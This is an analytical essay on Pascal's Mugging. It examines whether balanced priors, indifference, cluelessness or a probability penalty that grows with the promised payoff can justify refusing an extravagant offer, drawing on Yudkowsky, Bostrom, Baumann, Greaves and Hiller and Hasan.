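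Some commenters under Yudkowsky's 2007 post had already argued that typing "QWERTYUIOP" was exactly as likely to save the universe as to destroy it. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the priors of two different scenarios should match exactly. He gave the extreme example of a difference of 2^(-googolplex), where a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Even that difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, is still roughly 3^^^^3. To make the remainder harmless, the two probabilities would have to agree to within about one part in 3^^^^3, and an argument that allows them to differ by even a single bit cannot establish that.

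### Choosing a language that balances

Complexity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that something's complexity in two languages differs by at most a constant, the number of bits needed to describe one language in the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which their favourite hypothesis is simply "0" and all its rivals are extremely long. What makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. In the example above, the promise might take 100 bits and its opposite 101 in a language with a slightly shorter command for rewards, and the reverse in a language with a shorter command for punishments. Two agents using these languages would then disagree about whether to pay, even with the same evidence and values, and each would have about 4 billion units at stake.

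A defender of balance can use this freedom to get exact equality by taking any language and adding one bit to the front of every program. If the bit is 0, the program runs as before, and if it is 1, the program also reverses the sign of the payoff at the end. Every program for a promise then has a partner of the same length for the opposite promise, so the two hypotheses get the same prior, even when the agent counts all the programs and not just the shortest.

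But jimrandomh's objection applies to the choice of this language too. The extra bit imposes the balance requirement in another form. It also builds the agent's values into its beliefs, since the language has to specify which outcomes count as opposites. An agent who cares only about happiness and an agent who cares only about knowledge would need different languages, and so different priors, before either had seen any evidence.

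It can be hard even to say what the opposite of a claim is. Miserable days are a fairly natural opposite of happy days, but a threat to kill 3^^^^3 people could have several opposites, such as saving that many people from death or creating that many new ones, and nothing guarantees that either would be as good as the killings are bad. In *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, Wei Dai described a general way to find a scenario with any given utility, which is to search through all possible scenarios until one turns up that your brain assigns that utility. He was arguing that enormous harms cannot be very complex, but the same search would find an opposite for any promise. However, the program that runs the search has to include a description of your brain. If that takes a million bits, the promise and its opposite could still differ in probability by a factor of around 10^301,030. The user komponisto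 pointed out that the search also assumes the brain's utilities can be computed at all.

### Rival gods and equal ignorance

The idea that opposite claims cancel is familiar from the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. If there might be a god who rewards belief, there might also be a god who punishes it, so the first possibility gives no reason to believe. Yudkowsky thought this objection easily defeated the original wager. In his post, he imagines an Allah for every Christ and a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven.

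The objection works better against the Wager than against the mugger because infinite rewards make the exact probabilities irrelevant. Suppose a god who rewards belief has a probability of 1 in 10 and the Professor God has a probability of 1 in a trillion. Multiplying either probability by an infinite reward gives infinity, so the first god has no advantage in expected utility. If each god offers 10^18 happy days instead, the first offer is worth 10^17 expected days and the second only a million. When the rewards are finite, the two offers cancel only if they are equally probable.

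Even against the Wager, the objection doesn't show that belief and disbelief have equal expected utility. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the theory no longer ranks the two options. One commenter in 2007 thought other possible gods were irrelevant. He compared the Wager to a game in which choosing 1 wins you a lottery ticket and choosing 0 loses, while other people win and lose tickets at other tables. What happens at those tables is no reason to choose 0. The analogy is fair if the other gods are indifferent to your choice, but not if one of them takes away the ticket. Another commenter accepted that equally complex religious hypotheses might start with equal priors, but thought the evidence would almost certainly leave them with unequal posteriors.

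A more general argument for balance appeals to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. Unlike the argument from complexity, it yields exact equality. If an agent has no reason to think that typing "QWERTYUIOP" helps rather than harms, the principle gives both the same probability, so a possible benefit and an equally large harm cancel in the expected value, however large they are.

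The probabilities that indifference gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities, which is a well-known difficulty. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and you know nothing else. Indifference about the length of the edge gives a probability of 1/2 that it is under 1 centimetre. Indifference about the volume, which can be up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives a probability of only 1/8 that it is under 1 cubic centimetre, even though these are the same cubes. In the mugging, an agent could divide the possible results of paying into "help" and "harm" and give each the same probability. It could equally well divide them into "extra years of life", "extra wealth" and "pain", which makes help twice as probable as harm. Balance follows only if the agent divides the possibilities by the sign of their utility, and ignorance alone doesn't favour that division.

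There may also be reasons to expect harm and help to differ in probability. In a long argument in the 2010 thread about whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth, some people had said that this was as unlikely as the collider producing dragons. The user steven0461 objected that almost any sufficiently violent physical disturbance would end the world, whereas only a very particular one would produce dragons. On this reasoning, a huge and blind interference with the world is more likely to do great harm than equally great good, because there are many more ways to wreck a planet than to improve it. A deliberate benefactor might be an exception. But an agent who accepts the reasoning has a reason to think one outcome more probable than the other, so the principle of indifference no longer applies.

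A further problem is that an agent with a simplicity prior already has a method for comparing the two hypotheses. If their complexities are 100 and 101 bits, the principle of indifference can make them equally probable only by overruling that method. The agent would then use simplicity to set all its priors except those that might make it vulnerable to mugging.

### Exact balance can still leave the total undefined

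Even an agent that achieves exact balance may not satisfy the Anti-Mugging Axiom, although jimrandomh thought it would. This is because the probability of the opposite doesn't change the product of probability and utility for "paying brings +U", which can still grow without limit as U rises.

This matters when the agent adds up the consequences of all the offers it might receive, because the gains can sum to infinity and the losses to minus infinity. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post assumed that saving and killing were equally likely and added the results in two ways. Pairing each gain with the equal loss gives (3^^^3 − 3^^^3) + (3^^^^3 − 3^^^^3) + …, which is zero. But delaying each loss until after the next gain gives 3^^^3 + 3^^^^3 − 3^^^3 + 3^^^^^3 − 3^^^^3 + …, which grows without limit.

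The best-known case of this kind is the Pasadena game, from Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations* (2004). Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player receives 2^n/n when n is odd and pays 2^n/n when n is even. The first few payoffs are +2, −2, +8/3 and −4. The probability that the first heads comes on toss n is 2^(−n), so the products of probability and payoff are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they sum to ln 2, or about 0.69.

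The gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, have an infinite sum, and so do the losses, so changing the order of the terms can produce any total. We can get 1.5 by first adding gains until the total passes 1.5, at 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, or about 1.53. Subtracting the first loss, 1/2, leaves about 1.03. The next five gains, from 1/7 to 1/15, bring the total to about 1.52, and subtracting 1/4 takes it below 1.5 again. The gains and losses never run out, so this can go on forever, and the overshoots shrink towards zero because the terms do. The same procedure works for a million or minus a million. Bernhard Riemann proved the general theorem in the nineteenth century.

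The Pasadena game isn't balanced, because each gain has a different probability from the losses on either side of it. It becomes balanced if, when the first heads comes on toss n, a second fair coin toss determines whether the player wins or loses 2^(n+1)/n. Every win then has a loss of the same size and probability, which satisfies the balance requirement. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1 and −1, 1/2 and −1/2, 1/3 and −1/3, and so on.

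| Order of addition | First terms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each win with the matching loss | 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/3 + … | 0 |
| Two wins, then one loss | 1 + 1/2 − 1 + 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/2 + … | ln 2, about 0.69 |
| Four wins, then one loss | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 − 1 + … | ln 4, about 1.39 |
| One win, then two losses | 1 − 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/4 + … | −ln 2, about −0.69 |

Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, agree with Nover and Hájek that no order of summation has a special claim to be correct, which counts against the obvious response that the first order is the right one. The outcomes of a gamble are just possibilities with probabilities and payoffs, and expected utility theory has no rule for which to count first. *Perplexing expectations* suggests that additional axioms about preferences might give the Pasadena game a definite value. A defender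 of balance could add an axiom that matching gains and losses must be counted together, but that axiom would need its own justification.

*Exchange paradox* discusses a symmetrical game in which the grouping appears to change what a player should do. In one version, a host puts two amounts of money in two envelopes: 1 and 2 with probability 1/3, 2 and 4 with probability 2/9, 4 and 8 with probability 4/27, and so on, each pair being two-thirds as probable as the one before. A coin toss decides which player gets which envelope. A player who swaps is as likely to gain 4 as to lose 4, and the same is true for every other amount, so swapping satisfies the balance requirement.

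Yet suppose you open your envelope and find 4. The other envelope contains 2 with probability 3/5 or 8 with probability 2/5, so it is worth 4.4 on average, and you should swap. The same reasoning applies whatever you find, and to the other player too. Each group of possibilities contributes zero if you group them by pair of envelopes, but a gain if you group them by the amount you hold. *Exchange paradox* concludes that these separate expectations don't justify swapping, because the decision depends on their total, which is a series that doesn't converge and so has no meaningful value. This removes the argument for swapping, but the total is still not the zero that balancing the probabilities was supposed to give.

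When totals are undefined, comparing them can also fail to reveal an obvious preference. Sprenger and Heesen describe the Altadena game, which adds one dollar to every payoff of the Pasadena game and is therefore plainly better. But each game's expected value depends on the order in which its terms are summed, so the axioms of expected utility theory permit an agent to prefer the Pasadena game. A mugger's victim can be in the same position. If paying and refusing lead to the same balanced gamble, except that paying costs five dollars, refusing is better in every case. The agent can see this by comparing the options case by case, but not by comparing their undefined totals.

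Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing such games by what happens when somebody plays them many times. After enough plays of the Pasadena game, the average payoff is very probably close to ln 2. For the balanced version above, it is very probably close to zero, as a defender of balance wants. But these results leave out a small set of cases with extreme payoffs. Sprenger and Heesen point out that an agent who may ignore improbable outcomes could ignore the worst ones, which would make the game infinitely valuable, or the best ones, which would make it infinitely bad. One could reply that large gains and large losses should be disregarded evenly, but they say this assumes what it is supposed to prove. The objection seems especially strong in the mugging, since ignoring improbable outcomes would defeat the mugger without requiring balance.

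Exact balance works when expected absolute utility is finite, because every order of addition then gives the same total and the matching claims contribute nothing to it. But this finiteness condition is the all-events version of the Anti-Mugging Axiom, so balance helps only an agent that already satisfies that axiom. By de Blanc's theorem, an agent with a simplicity prior and an unbounded, computable utility function does not satisfy the axiom.

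## Whether hearing the offer upsets the balance

The mugger's offer creates a new problem even for an agent with exactly balanced priors and a finite expected utility. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, one reader asked why keeping the five dollars should make the deaths more likely and not less. Another replied, "Because he said so," reasoning that people are true to their word more often than chance would predict. A third was willing to ignore the "QWERTYUIOP" hypothesis but thought the mugger's threat was different because it gave a little evidence for one side.

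Even very slight evidence for the mugger's promise can upset the balance. Suppose "paying brings +U" and "paying brings −U" both start with probability p. Let r be the likelihood ratio of the mugger's words for the first claim over the second. If the words leave the second probability at p, they raise the first to rp, and paying has an expected value of rpU − pU, or (r − 1)pU. Suppose p = 10^(−30), U = 10^50 happy days and r = 1.000001, so that the words favour the promise by one part in a million. The expected value of paying is then 10^(−6) × 10^(−30) × 10^50, or 10^14 happy days. Bostrom's Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so on this calculation he should hand it over.

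He keeps the wallet only if (r − 1)pU is at most 1, so r can exceed 1 by at most 1/(pU). That limit is 10^(−20) for 10^50 days, 10^(−30) for 10^60 days, and 10^(−70) for 10^100 days. Similar limits apply below 1, because if r were too small, he would sacrifice almost anything to avoid paying. These figures assume that p is fixed, but a simplicity prior would barely lower p between 10^50 and 10^100 days, so r must still approach 1 almost as fast as U grows.

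This is a decay condition on evidence, since it requires that the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal can learn from his words about whether paying helps or harms. Balance was attractive because it seemed to let Pascal refuse without doubting large promises more than small ones. If p itself were inversely proportional to the payoff, pU would stay constant and r would hardly matter, but then Pascal could refuse without balance.

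### How weak the mugger's word would have to be

Some commenters in 2007 argued that a huge claim is poor evidence. If the mugger really comes from outside the Matrix, what we know about the honesty of ordinary people may not apply to him. If he doesn't, his opening claim is an outrageous lie told for money. A being with real powers might also exaggerate them by a factor of ten or a hundred and ask for ten dollars instead of five.

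One respondent answered the first argument by saying that the link between words and deeds would be weaker for such a being but still above zero. Another answered the second by calculating that even if the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is only 1/√(3^^^3), multiplying it by 3^^^3 lives gives √(3^^^3) lives, which is still unimaginably many. The arguments also don't explain why the link should weaken in proportion to the payoff. If the mugger offered 10^60 days instead of 10^50, his words would have to be ten billion times weaker as evidence, and it is hard to see what about his motives could change that much. Yudkowsky replied, "Nothing could possibly be that weak," when somebody suggested that the mugger's statement might be weak enough evidence to resolve most of the problem.

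In a smaller case from the same discussion, an unarmed mugger claims that his friend, a professional sniper, is watching through a telescopic sight. The commenter who proposed it wanted to show that people who take every such claim seriously will have no money left for more ordinary dangers. An opponent asked only whether refusing made the sniper slightly more likely to shoot. Refusing surely does, and few people would think a secret sniper equally likely to shoot those who pay.

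*A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* argues for disregarding what the mugger says on the grounds that an agent's utility function should apply to low-level descriptions of the world, which don't refer directly to anybody's words. Merely talking about 3^^^^3 units of disutility is then nowhere near enough evidence to bring a hypothesis with that much disutility to the agent's attention. This is sensible advice for somebody with limited time to think. But an agent that adds up expected utility over all hypotheses was already counting this one before the mugger spoke, because it includes hypotheses however little evidence supports them.

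A limit on r would also be dangerous if it covered deeds as well as words. *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 post, raises a related problem with extremely small priors. Someone who gives a probability below 1 in 10^(10^100) to a stranger's saving 10^(10^100) lives should apparently keep disbelieving him even after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. A defender of balance could restrict the limit to words, since naming a number is far easier than producing the silhouette. That would explain why r is close to 1 for a mere promise, but Pascal needs it to be within 10^(−20) of 1.

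### Four ways to answer the mugger

In a 2023 dialogue in the journal *Dialogue*, Hiller and Hasan try to defend balance after the offer. Their Pascal refuses to give a probability until he hears the sum, because whoever goes second in a game of naming the higher number can always win. The mugger then asks for a formula that gives the chance of delivery for every possible number of days. Pascal offers the earlier formula, 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000), and guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1 in 2^x. Multiplying the days by both probabilities and adding over every x gives an expected gain of about 2 × 10^(−9) of a day. Hiller and Hasan print half that figure, but the difference doesn't affect the choice.

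The Boss's 2^x silent colleagues cancel the 1 in 2^x, so the terms of the sum climb towards a millionth of a day each and the total grows without limit. Pascal divides everything by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is so unlikely, but this only slows the growth. At about 10^(−24) of a day per term, the total still passes one day after roughly 10^24 terms. His second formula, with 2^x in the denominator, does bring the total down. If he gives the colleagues a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, it comes to about 5 × 10^(−24) of a day. This is about fifty times the published figure of 10^(−25), but still too small to justify handing over a wallet.

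Pascal then sums up his predicament as a choice among four bad options:

1. He can set a lowest probability for any promise, in which case the mugger will promise enough to overcome it.
2. He can let the probability fall at the same rate as the reward rises, in which case the colleagues turn the offer into something like a St. Petersburg game.
3. He can make the probability fall exponentially faster than the reward rises, but then he will have to keep changing the formula as he hears more about the Boss, which is ad hoc.
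4. He can refuse to give probabilities, but he has no independent reason to refuse here, and he would have to wonder whether he could give probabilities for anything else.

It is only partly fair to call the third option ad hoc. Pascal protests that his first formula assumed there were no other muggers. Learning about 2^x colleagues is new evidence, and the chance that each of them will deliver may reasonably differ from the chance that one man alone would. But Pascal admits that he has no reason for the exponent he chose, and he would have to choose again if the Boss announced a larger staff.

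### Rewards for keeping the wallet

A Mysterious Stranger then asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. One of the mugger's supposed friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has insisted that everything metaphysically possible has a probability above zero, and he can't give a lower bound for the probability of this outcome. Expected utility compares the results of paying with the results of refusing, and so far Pascal has counted outlandish possibilities only for paying.

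Hiller and Hasan call a possibility decision-theoretically salient when an agent has taken it into account, individually or as part of a series, in making a decision. They think the mugger tricks Pascal by making remote rewards for paying salient while equally remote rewards for refusing go unnoticed. Their view is a version of the balance requirement that matches probabilities across the two acts, but the probabilities have to match after Pascal has heard the offer.

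The mugger asks whether giving his word earns him some extra credence. Pascal first answers that any scenario that undermines the laws of nature has about the same tiny chance as any other. That can't be right in general, because two independent miracles together are less probable than either alone. The Stranger therefore suggests that each unlikely outcome in one set has a partner in another set with the same probability and reward. For example, if Pascal hands over his wallet, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink, and if he keeps it, it might fly into his own sink.

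When the mugger says that his sink is probably bigger, the Stranger replies that, whatever the differences between particular pairs, Pascal has no reason to give one set a greater total expected value than the other. The Stranger concedes that if the totals differed, "then maybe he should take your offer".

The argument therefore depends on the totals being equal, and having no reason to favour one side is weaker than having a reason to think both sides exactly equal. Pascal also seems to have a reason to favour paying, since a man in front of him has promised to reward it and nobody has promised to reward refusal. If one of the friends spoke up, Pascal would have testimony on both sides, but he would have to compare the numbers. A friend who promises 10^60 days for refusing outbids a mugger who promises 10^50 for paying, and the mugger can always raise his offer.

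Reversing the offer helps to show whether the mugger's words are evidence or only draw Pascal's attention to a possibility. If they only draw his attention, then once he has thought about both sides, his choice should not depend on which act the mugger promises to reward. But one commenter in 2007 imagined a mugger who had robbed you before over minor things and had always kept his word. With that record, his words should change your choice when the stakes are ordinary, and reversing his offer should reverse their effect. Another commenter thought a brain disease that causes compulsive lying would be an enormously more probable explanation of his latest claim than magic powers. A third replied that "enormously higher probability is not 1". A shorter record makes the mugger's word weaker evidence, but there is no obvious point at which it becomes exactly neutral.

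Even noticing a possibility might be evidence. A participant in the same discussion suggested that an operator of the simulation could have put the thought about "QWERTYUIOP" in your mind. This is fanciful, but so are the other hypotheses with a probability of 10^(−30). A difference of one part in a million between them is enough to decide the matter.

If the mugger offers infinitely many possible rewards, Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal may discount them all if he can match them one to one with a symmetrical series of rewards for refusing. The result depends on how he groups the terms, as in the balanced version of the Pasadena game. Suppose every reward on either side contributes one expected day. If he matches the second reward for paying with the first for refusing, the third with the second, and so on, the first reward for paying is unmatched, which leaves one day in favour of paying.

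### Which small risks cancel

Hiller and Hasan don't want Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. Driving a car carries a slight risk of making the world worse through its greenhouse gases. Driving might also make the world better, but harm is more likely, so the risk gives Pascal a reason not to go for frivolous drives.

The mugger argues that Pascal's reasoning would let him dismiss any danger by dividing it finely enough. He might knock Pascal out 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on, each with a tiny probability. The Stranger replies that each of these possibilities counts for less if Pascal moves away, and that Pascal faces no matching set of blows in his new position. The blows therefore don't cancel, however finely the mugger divides them.

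On this account, these cases differ from the mugging because Pascal has a definite reason to expect more harm from one act than from the other. The distinction makes sense, but it uses reasons, which vary in strength, to settle whether two possibilities cancel, which is all or nothing. If even slight testimony counts as a reason, the mugger's offer should be treated like the car case. If it doesn't, the rule needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough, and in the opening example, whether a one-in-a-million advantage counts makes a difference of 10^14 days.

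The many-muggers argument helps less against *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, in which the mugger appeals to the long-term future instead of magic. Hiller and Hasan acknowledge that their rebuttal works here only to the extent that the risks to future people are symmetrical with scenarios nobody had noticed. They believe at least some of the risks are symmetrical in this way, but leave their reasons for another occasion.

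Their Pascal also wonders whether the argument applies to the St. Petersburg game, which he has just paid a million rubles to play, winning four. In his version, each possible number of heads contributes half a ruble to the expected value. After fifty heads in a row, he would worry that he was crazy or in a faulty simulation, and might think he was equally likely to get the reward whichever way the coin landed. If all the outcomes with fifty or more heads cancelled out, the game would be worth about 25 rubles. But the house has promised those prizes only for heads, so Pascal would again have to treat an explicit promise as no evidence.

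### An offer that counts against the mugger

The Stranger's other argument uses Bayes' theorem. A Boss with unlimited powers would be unlikely to try to get Pascal's wallet, whereas an ordinary swindler would try. The attempted mugging is therefore more probable if no one involved has superpowers than if someone does, so it is evidence that no one does. Hiller and Hasan conclude that the mugger's testimony should not increase Pascal's credence in what the mugger claims, contrary to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest.

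This seems right about the mugger's powers, but he can offset any fixed reduction in probability by offering more. Suppose that beings with such powers are a thousand times less likely than swindlers to ask for a wallet. Pascal's probability then falls from 10^(−16) to 10^(−19), and the expected gain from an offer of 10^18 days is a tenth of a day, so Pascal refuses. The mugger can offer 10^21 days instead, which brings the expected gain back to 100 days.

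The balance depends on how the reward for paying compares with the reward for refusing, and therefore on who would reward a refusal. Suppose three stories each have a prior of 10^(−30) and the reward is always 10^50 days. Suppose also that Pascal's overall chance of hearing such an offer is 1 in 1,000, and that nearly all such offers would come from swindlers.

| Story | Chance of this offer if the story is true | Probability after the offer | Expected days |
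|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger has powers and rewards people who pay | 2 in a million | 2 × 10^(−33) | 2 × 10^17 for paying |
| The mugger has powers and rewards people who refuse | 1 in a million | 10^(−33) | 10^17 for refusing |
| The mugger is a swindler, and a hidden power rewards people who refuse him | 1 in 1,000 | 10^(−30) | 10^20 for refusing |

If Pascal considers only the two stories in which the mugger has powers, hearing the offer makes both hundreds of times less probable, but paying is still better by 10^17 days. If he also considers the story with the hidden power, refusing is better by almost 10^20 days. He would expect an offer from a swindler in that story, so hearing it doesn't change the story's probability.

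Pascal refuses to pay, but the money he would lose plays no part in his decision. By the same reasoning, he should spend his savings on looking for muggers to refuse. Someone could then propose a hidden power that rewards generosity to swindlers, which would cancel the one that rewards refusal and put paying ahead again. In 2007, Yudkowsky replied "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." to a commenter who complained that he was assuming the difference had to favour paying.

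### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers face a similar difficulty with the unknown consequences of everyday acts. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves starts from the fact that even trivial acts have large effects that nobody can foresee. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive, and so everything those children do. The actual effects are unlikely to cancel out. If a million independent effects are each as likely to add 1 to the value of the world as to subtract 1, their total will be about 800 away from zero on average.

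Their contributions to expected value can still cancel. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exact counterpart in which not helping her does, and neither story is more plausible. Greaves thinks it is rational to give such counterparts equal probabilities, and that this kind of simple cluelessness therefore poses no problem for decisions. She accepts that an unrestricted principle of indifference leads to contradictions and that nobody yet knows exactly how to restrict it. But she argues that some version must be right, because statisticians rely on one when they use a flat prior to interpret medical trials.

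This gives balance some support independent of muggers, at least for acts such as typing "QWERTYUIOP". It is harder to apply once the mugger has spoken. Greaves says we should count an effect as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely after one act than after another, even if it is extremely unlikely either way. If the mugger's word gives Pascal such a reason, the promised days are foreseeable in this sense, and foreseeable effects stay in the calculation.

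Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the other to, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population. The consequences for other people could be good or bad, and may be larger than the benefit to the children. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few aren't symmetrical, so our uncertainty doesn't justify treating the two claims as equally probable.

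The mugger's offer seems closer to the bednets case than to the old lady case. The man's word counts in favour of the offer, and the oddity of an all-powerful being wanting ten livres counts against it. These considerations differ in kind, and nothing suggests they would balance to within one part in 10^20.

### A range of probabilities

Greaves tentatively explores an account of complex cluelessness in which agents have imprecise probabilities. When the evidence does not determine a single probability function, the agent has a set of them. Pascal's set might include every value of r from 0.999999 to 1.000001. With p and U as before, the expected gain from paying ranges from −10^14 to +10^14 days, and the wallet's value of one day makes almost no difference.

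Greaves considers three rules for choosing with such a set. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set, so Pascal may either pay or refuse. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any of the functions, so he may not pay and may not refuse. Under a supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether each act is permissible. Greaves finds this rule the most promising explanation of the deep discomfort people feel in such situations, but none of the three implies that Pascal should keep his wallet.

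The liberal rule at least lets him walk away. But it would also let him pay if the mugger demanded everything he owned, or if a passer-by offered him a hundred happy days to refuse, because both amounts are tiny compared with the range. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen calls this the maximality rule and argues that, when indirect effects are both overwhelmingly important and inscrutable, it is in tension with many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed.

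Even permission to refuse depends on which functions are in Pascal's set. If every function gives the mugger's word a little positive weight, such as an r of at least 1.0000001, they all favour paying, and the liberal rule requires Pascal to pay. He may keep his wallet only if the set contains at least one function on which the offer does not favour the promise by more than one part in 10^20. Hiller and Hasan's Bayesian argument gives him a reason to include functions on which the offer counts against paying, which makes it more useful here than as a proof of exact balance.

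A more orthodox Bayesian would tell Pascal to settle on a single probability function and follow it. Greaves thinks this may be the right response to cluelessness in general, and she notes that most people choose degree courses and jobs on inconclusive arguments without being especially troubled. In such choices, weighing the arguments slightly differently usually makes little difference to the expected value, but for Pascal, moving r from 0.999999 to 1.000001 changes the expected value of paying by 200 trillion happy days.

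## Requiring that probability fall as the promised payoff rises

If large promises lose credibility fast enough, Pascal can keep his wallet without balancing one remote possibility against another. The decay requirement is that, for some constant C, the agent gives a bare promise of any payoff u a probability of at most C/u. A bare promise is one backed only by the speaker's word. For threats, u is the size of the harm. The payoff times its probability then never exceeds C. Suppose C is a tenth of a happy day. Bostrom's Pascal must give the promise of 10^18 days a probability of at most 1 in 10^19, a thousandth of the figure he actually gave, and a promise of 10^36 days at most 1 in 10^37. Either promise is then worth at most a tenth of a day, while the wallet is worth a whole day.

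The mugger can still win by producing evidence that raises the probability above C/u, but he gains nothing by naming a bigger number. This meets the family requirement from the 2010 thread by changing beliefs without changing utilities. The requirement's proposer had no reason for it besides immunity to mugging, and other writers have tried to supply one.

### Bigger promises are harder to keep

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replied to Bostrom with some simple games. In the first, two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so nobody wants to go first. In the second, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because the second player still wins whenever m is larger than n. Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal to go first by asking for a probability before he names a reward. Baumann denies that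 Pascal has a probability to give that is independent of the reward. He argues that Pascal's credence should fall as the promised reward grows, so that the reward times the probability stays below the value of the wallet.

Pascal already reasons this way about the 20,000 livres at the start of Bostrom's *Pascal’s Mugging*, and Baumann remarks that the mugger doesn't object.

This principle is useful to anyone who lends money, so the case for it doesn't depend on the mugging. But *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* replies to Baumann that the principle works because people have limited resources, and the mugger from the Seventh Dimension claims to have no limits. He would use the same magic to produce any amount of utility, so Pascal's credence should depend on whether he has the magic, not on how much he promises.

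Baumann's view is tenable if Pascal thinks that every magic power has a ceiling and that high ceilings are less likely than low ones. If the probability of a ceiling above u falls in proportion to 1/u, the decay requirement holds. But Pascal must then give zero probability to a magician who is willing to keep his promise and whose power has no ceiling, since any fixed positive probability would violate the requirement. Experience with debtors gives him reason to think such magicians unlikely, but not to give them zero probability.

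*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* criticizes Baumann for merely calling it implausible that the probability of payment is independent of the amount promised, and tries to prove that there can't be such a probability. The mugger might be a robot running any program. The probability that he will keep his word is then the fraction of programs that pay what he promised. No procedure can compute this fraction, for the same reason that none can decide in general whether a program will halt. The essay concludes that Pascal must wait for the details of the offer before assigning a probability.

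However, the mugger doesn't need an exact figure. If Pascal can describe one program that keeps every promise, the fraction is at least that program's weight, and the mugger can multiply that weight by a large enough reward. Uncomputability also affects the probabilities Pascal would form after hearing the offer, since no procedure computes the simplicity prior exactly either.

### Treating the offer as a rough estimate

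Holden Karnofsky proposed a statistical reason in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was criticizing donors who rank charities by expected value calculations without allowing for how rough those calculations are. In one of his examples, a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. Under that formula, three five-star reviews give a score of about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give about 4.70.

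Karnofsky applies the same correction to the mugger's claim. Suppose an agent has learned from experience that the value of its actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims that paying is worth X, but this estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, which means its error has a standard deviation of X. The usual way to combine the prior and the claim is to weight each by 1 divided by its variance. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the claim a weight of 1/X², which gives paying an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). This value is highest at X = 1, where it is 0.5, and falls as the mugger promises more, to about 0.1 at X = 10 and 0.01 at X = 100.

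This kind of correction is well supported outside the mugging, since statisticians use it whenever they combine a noisy measurement with background knowledge. But most of the protection comes from assuming that the error grows with the claim. If the error has a fixed standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is X/101, which rises with X, and a claim of one million is still worth about 9,900. The adjusted value stays below a fixed ceiling only if the variance of the error grows at least as fast as X. Extreme claims plausibly have very large errors, but assuming that the errors grow this fast comes close to assuming the decay requirement.

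The bell curve also assigns extreme values much smaller probabilities than life experience could support. It gives a value more than 100 standard deviations above the mean a probability of about 10^(−2174). A person who lives eighty years sees about 29,000 days, which is perhaps enough to learn that something is rare but not to distinguish a daily chance of 10^(−10) from one of 10^(−2174). GiveWell also allows for a log-normal prior, and the same calculation then applies to logarithms. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the correction halves the logarithm of the claim. A claim of 10^40 times the typical value shrinks only to about 10^20 times that value, so the mugger can succeed by raising his offer.

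### One person in N

Robin Hanson proposed a reason for this requirement in a comment of 21 October 2007 under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. He suggested that the number of people hurt should have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky turned this into a leverage penalty, under which the prior probability of being in a position to affect a given number of people falls in proportion to that number.

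Suppose there are M people, and at most one person decides each person's fate. There are then at most M pairs of a decider and someone whose fate he decides. Anyone who decides the fates of N people accounts for N of these pairs, so at most M/N people can do so. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 1 in N chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky's version allows each fate to be decided on up to ten occasions, with up to ten people sharing the responsibility each time, which raises the limit to 100/N.

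When an agent uses this prior, the number of lives cancels out. If the mugger's evidence has a likelihood ratio L that is much smaller than N, it changes the agent's probability from 1/N to about L/N. Multiplying this by N lives leaves about L expected lives. The table shows this for evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion.

| Lives promised | Prior | Probability after the evidence | Expected lives saved |
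|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^(−18) | 10^(−9) | 1 billion |
| 10^100 | 10^(−100) | 10^(−91) | 1 billion |
| 3^^^3 | 1/3^^^3 | 10^9/3^^^3 | 1 billion |

If the mugger offers no evidence, L is about 1 and paying saves about one expected life, which would be a bargain at five dollars, as Yudkowsky's mugger points out. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the ordinary penalty for complexity. If the story about the Matrix takes 50 bits to describe, the expected gain from paying falls to about 10^(−15) lives, and the mugger must provide 50 bits of evidence to bring it back to about one life.

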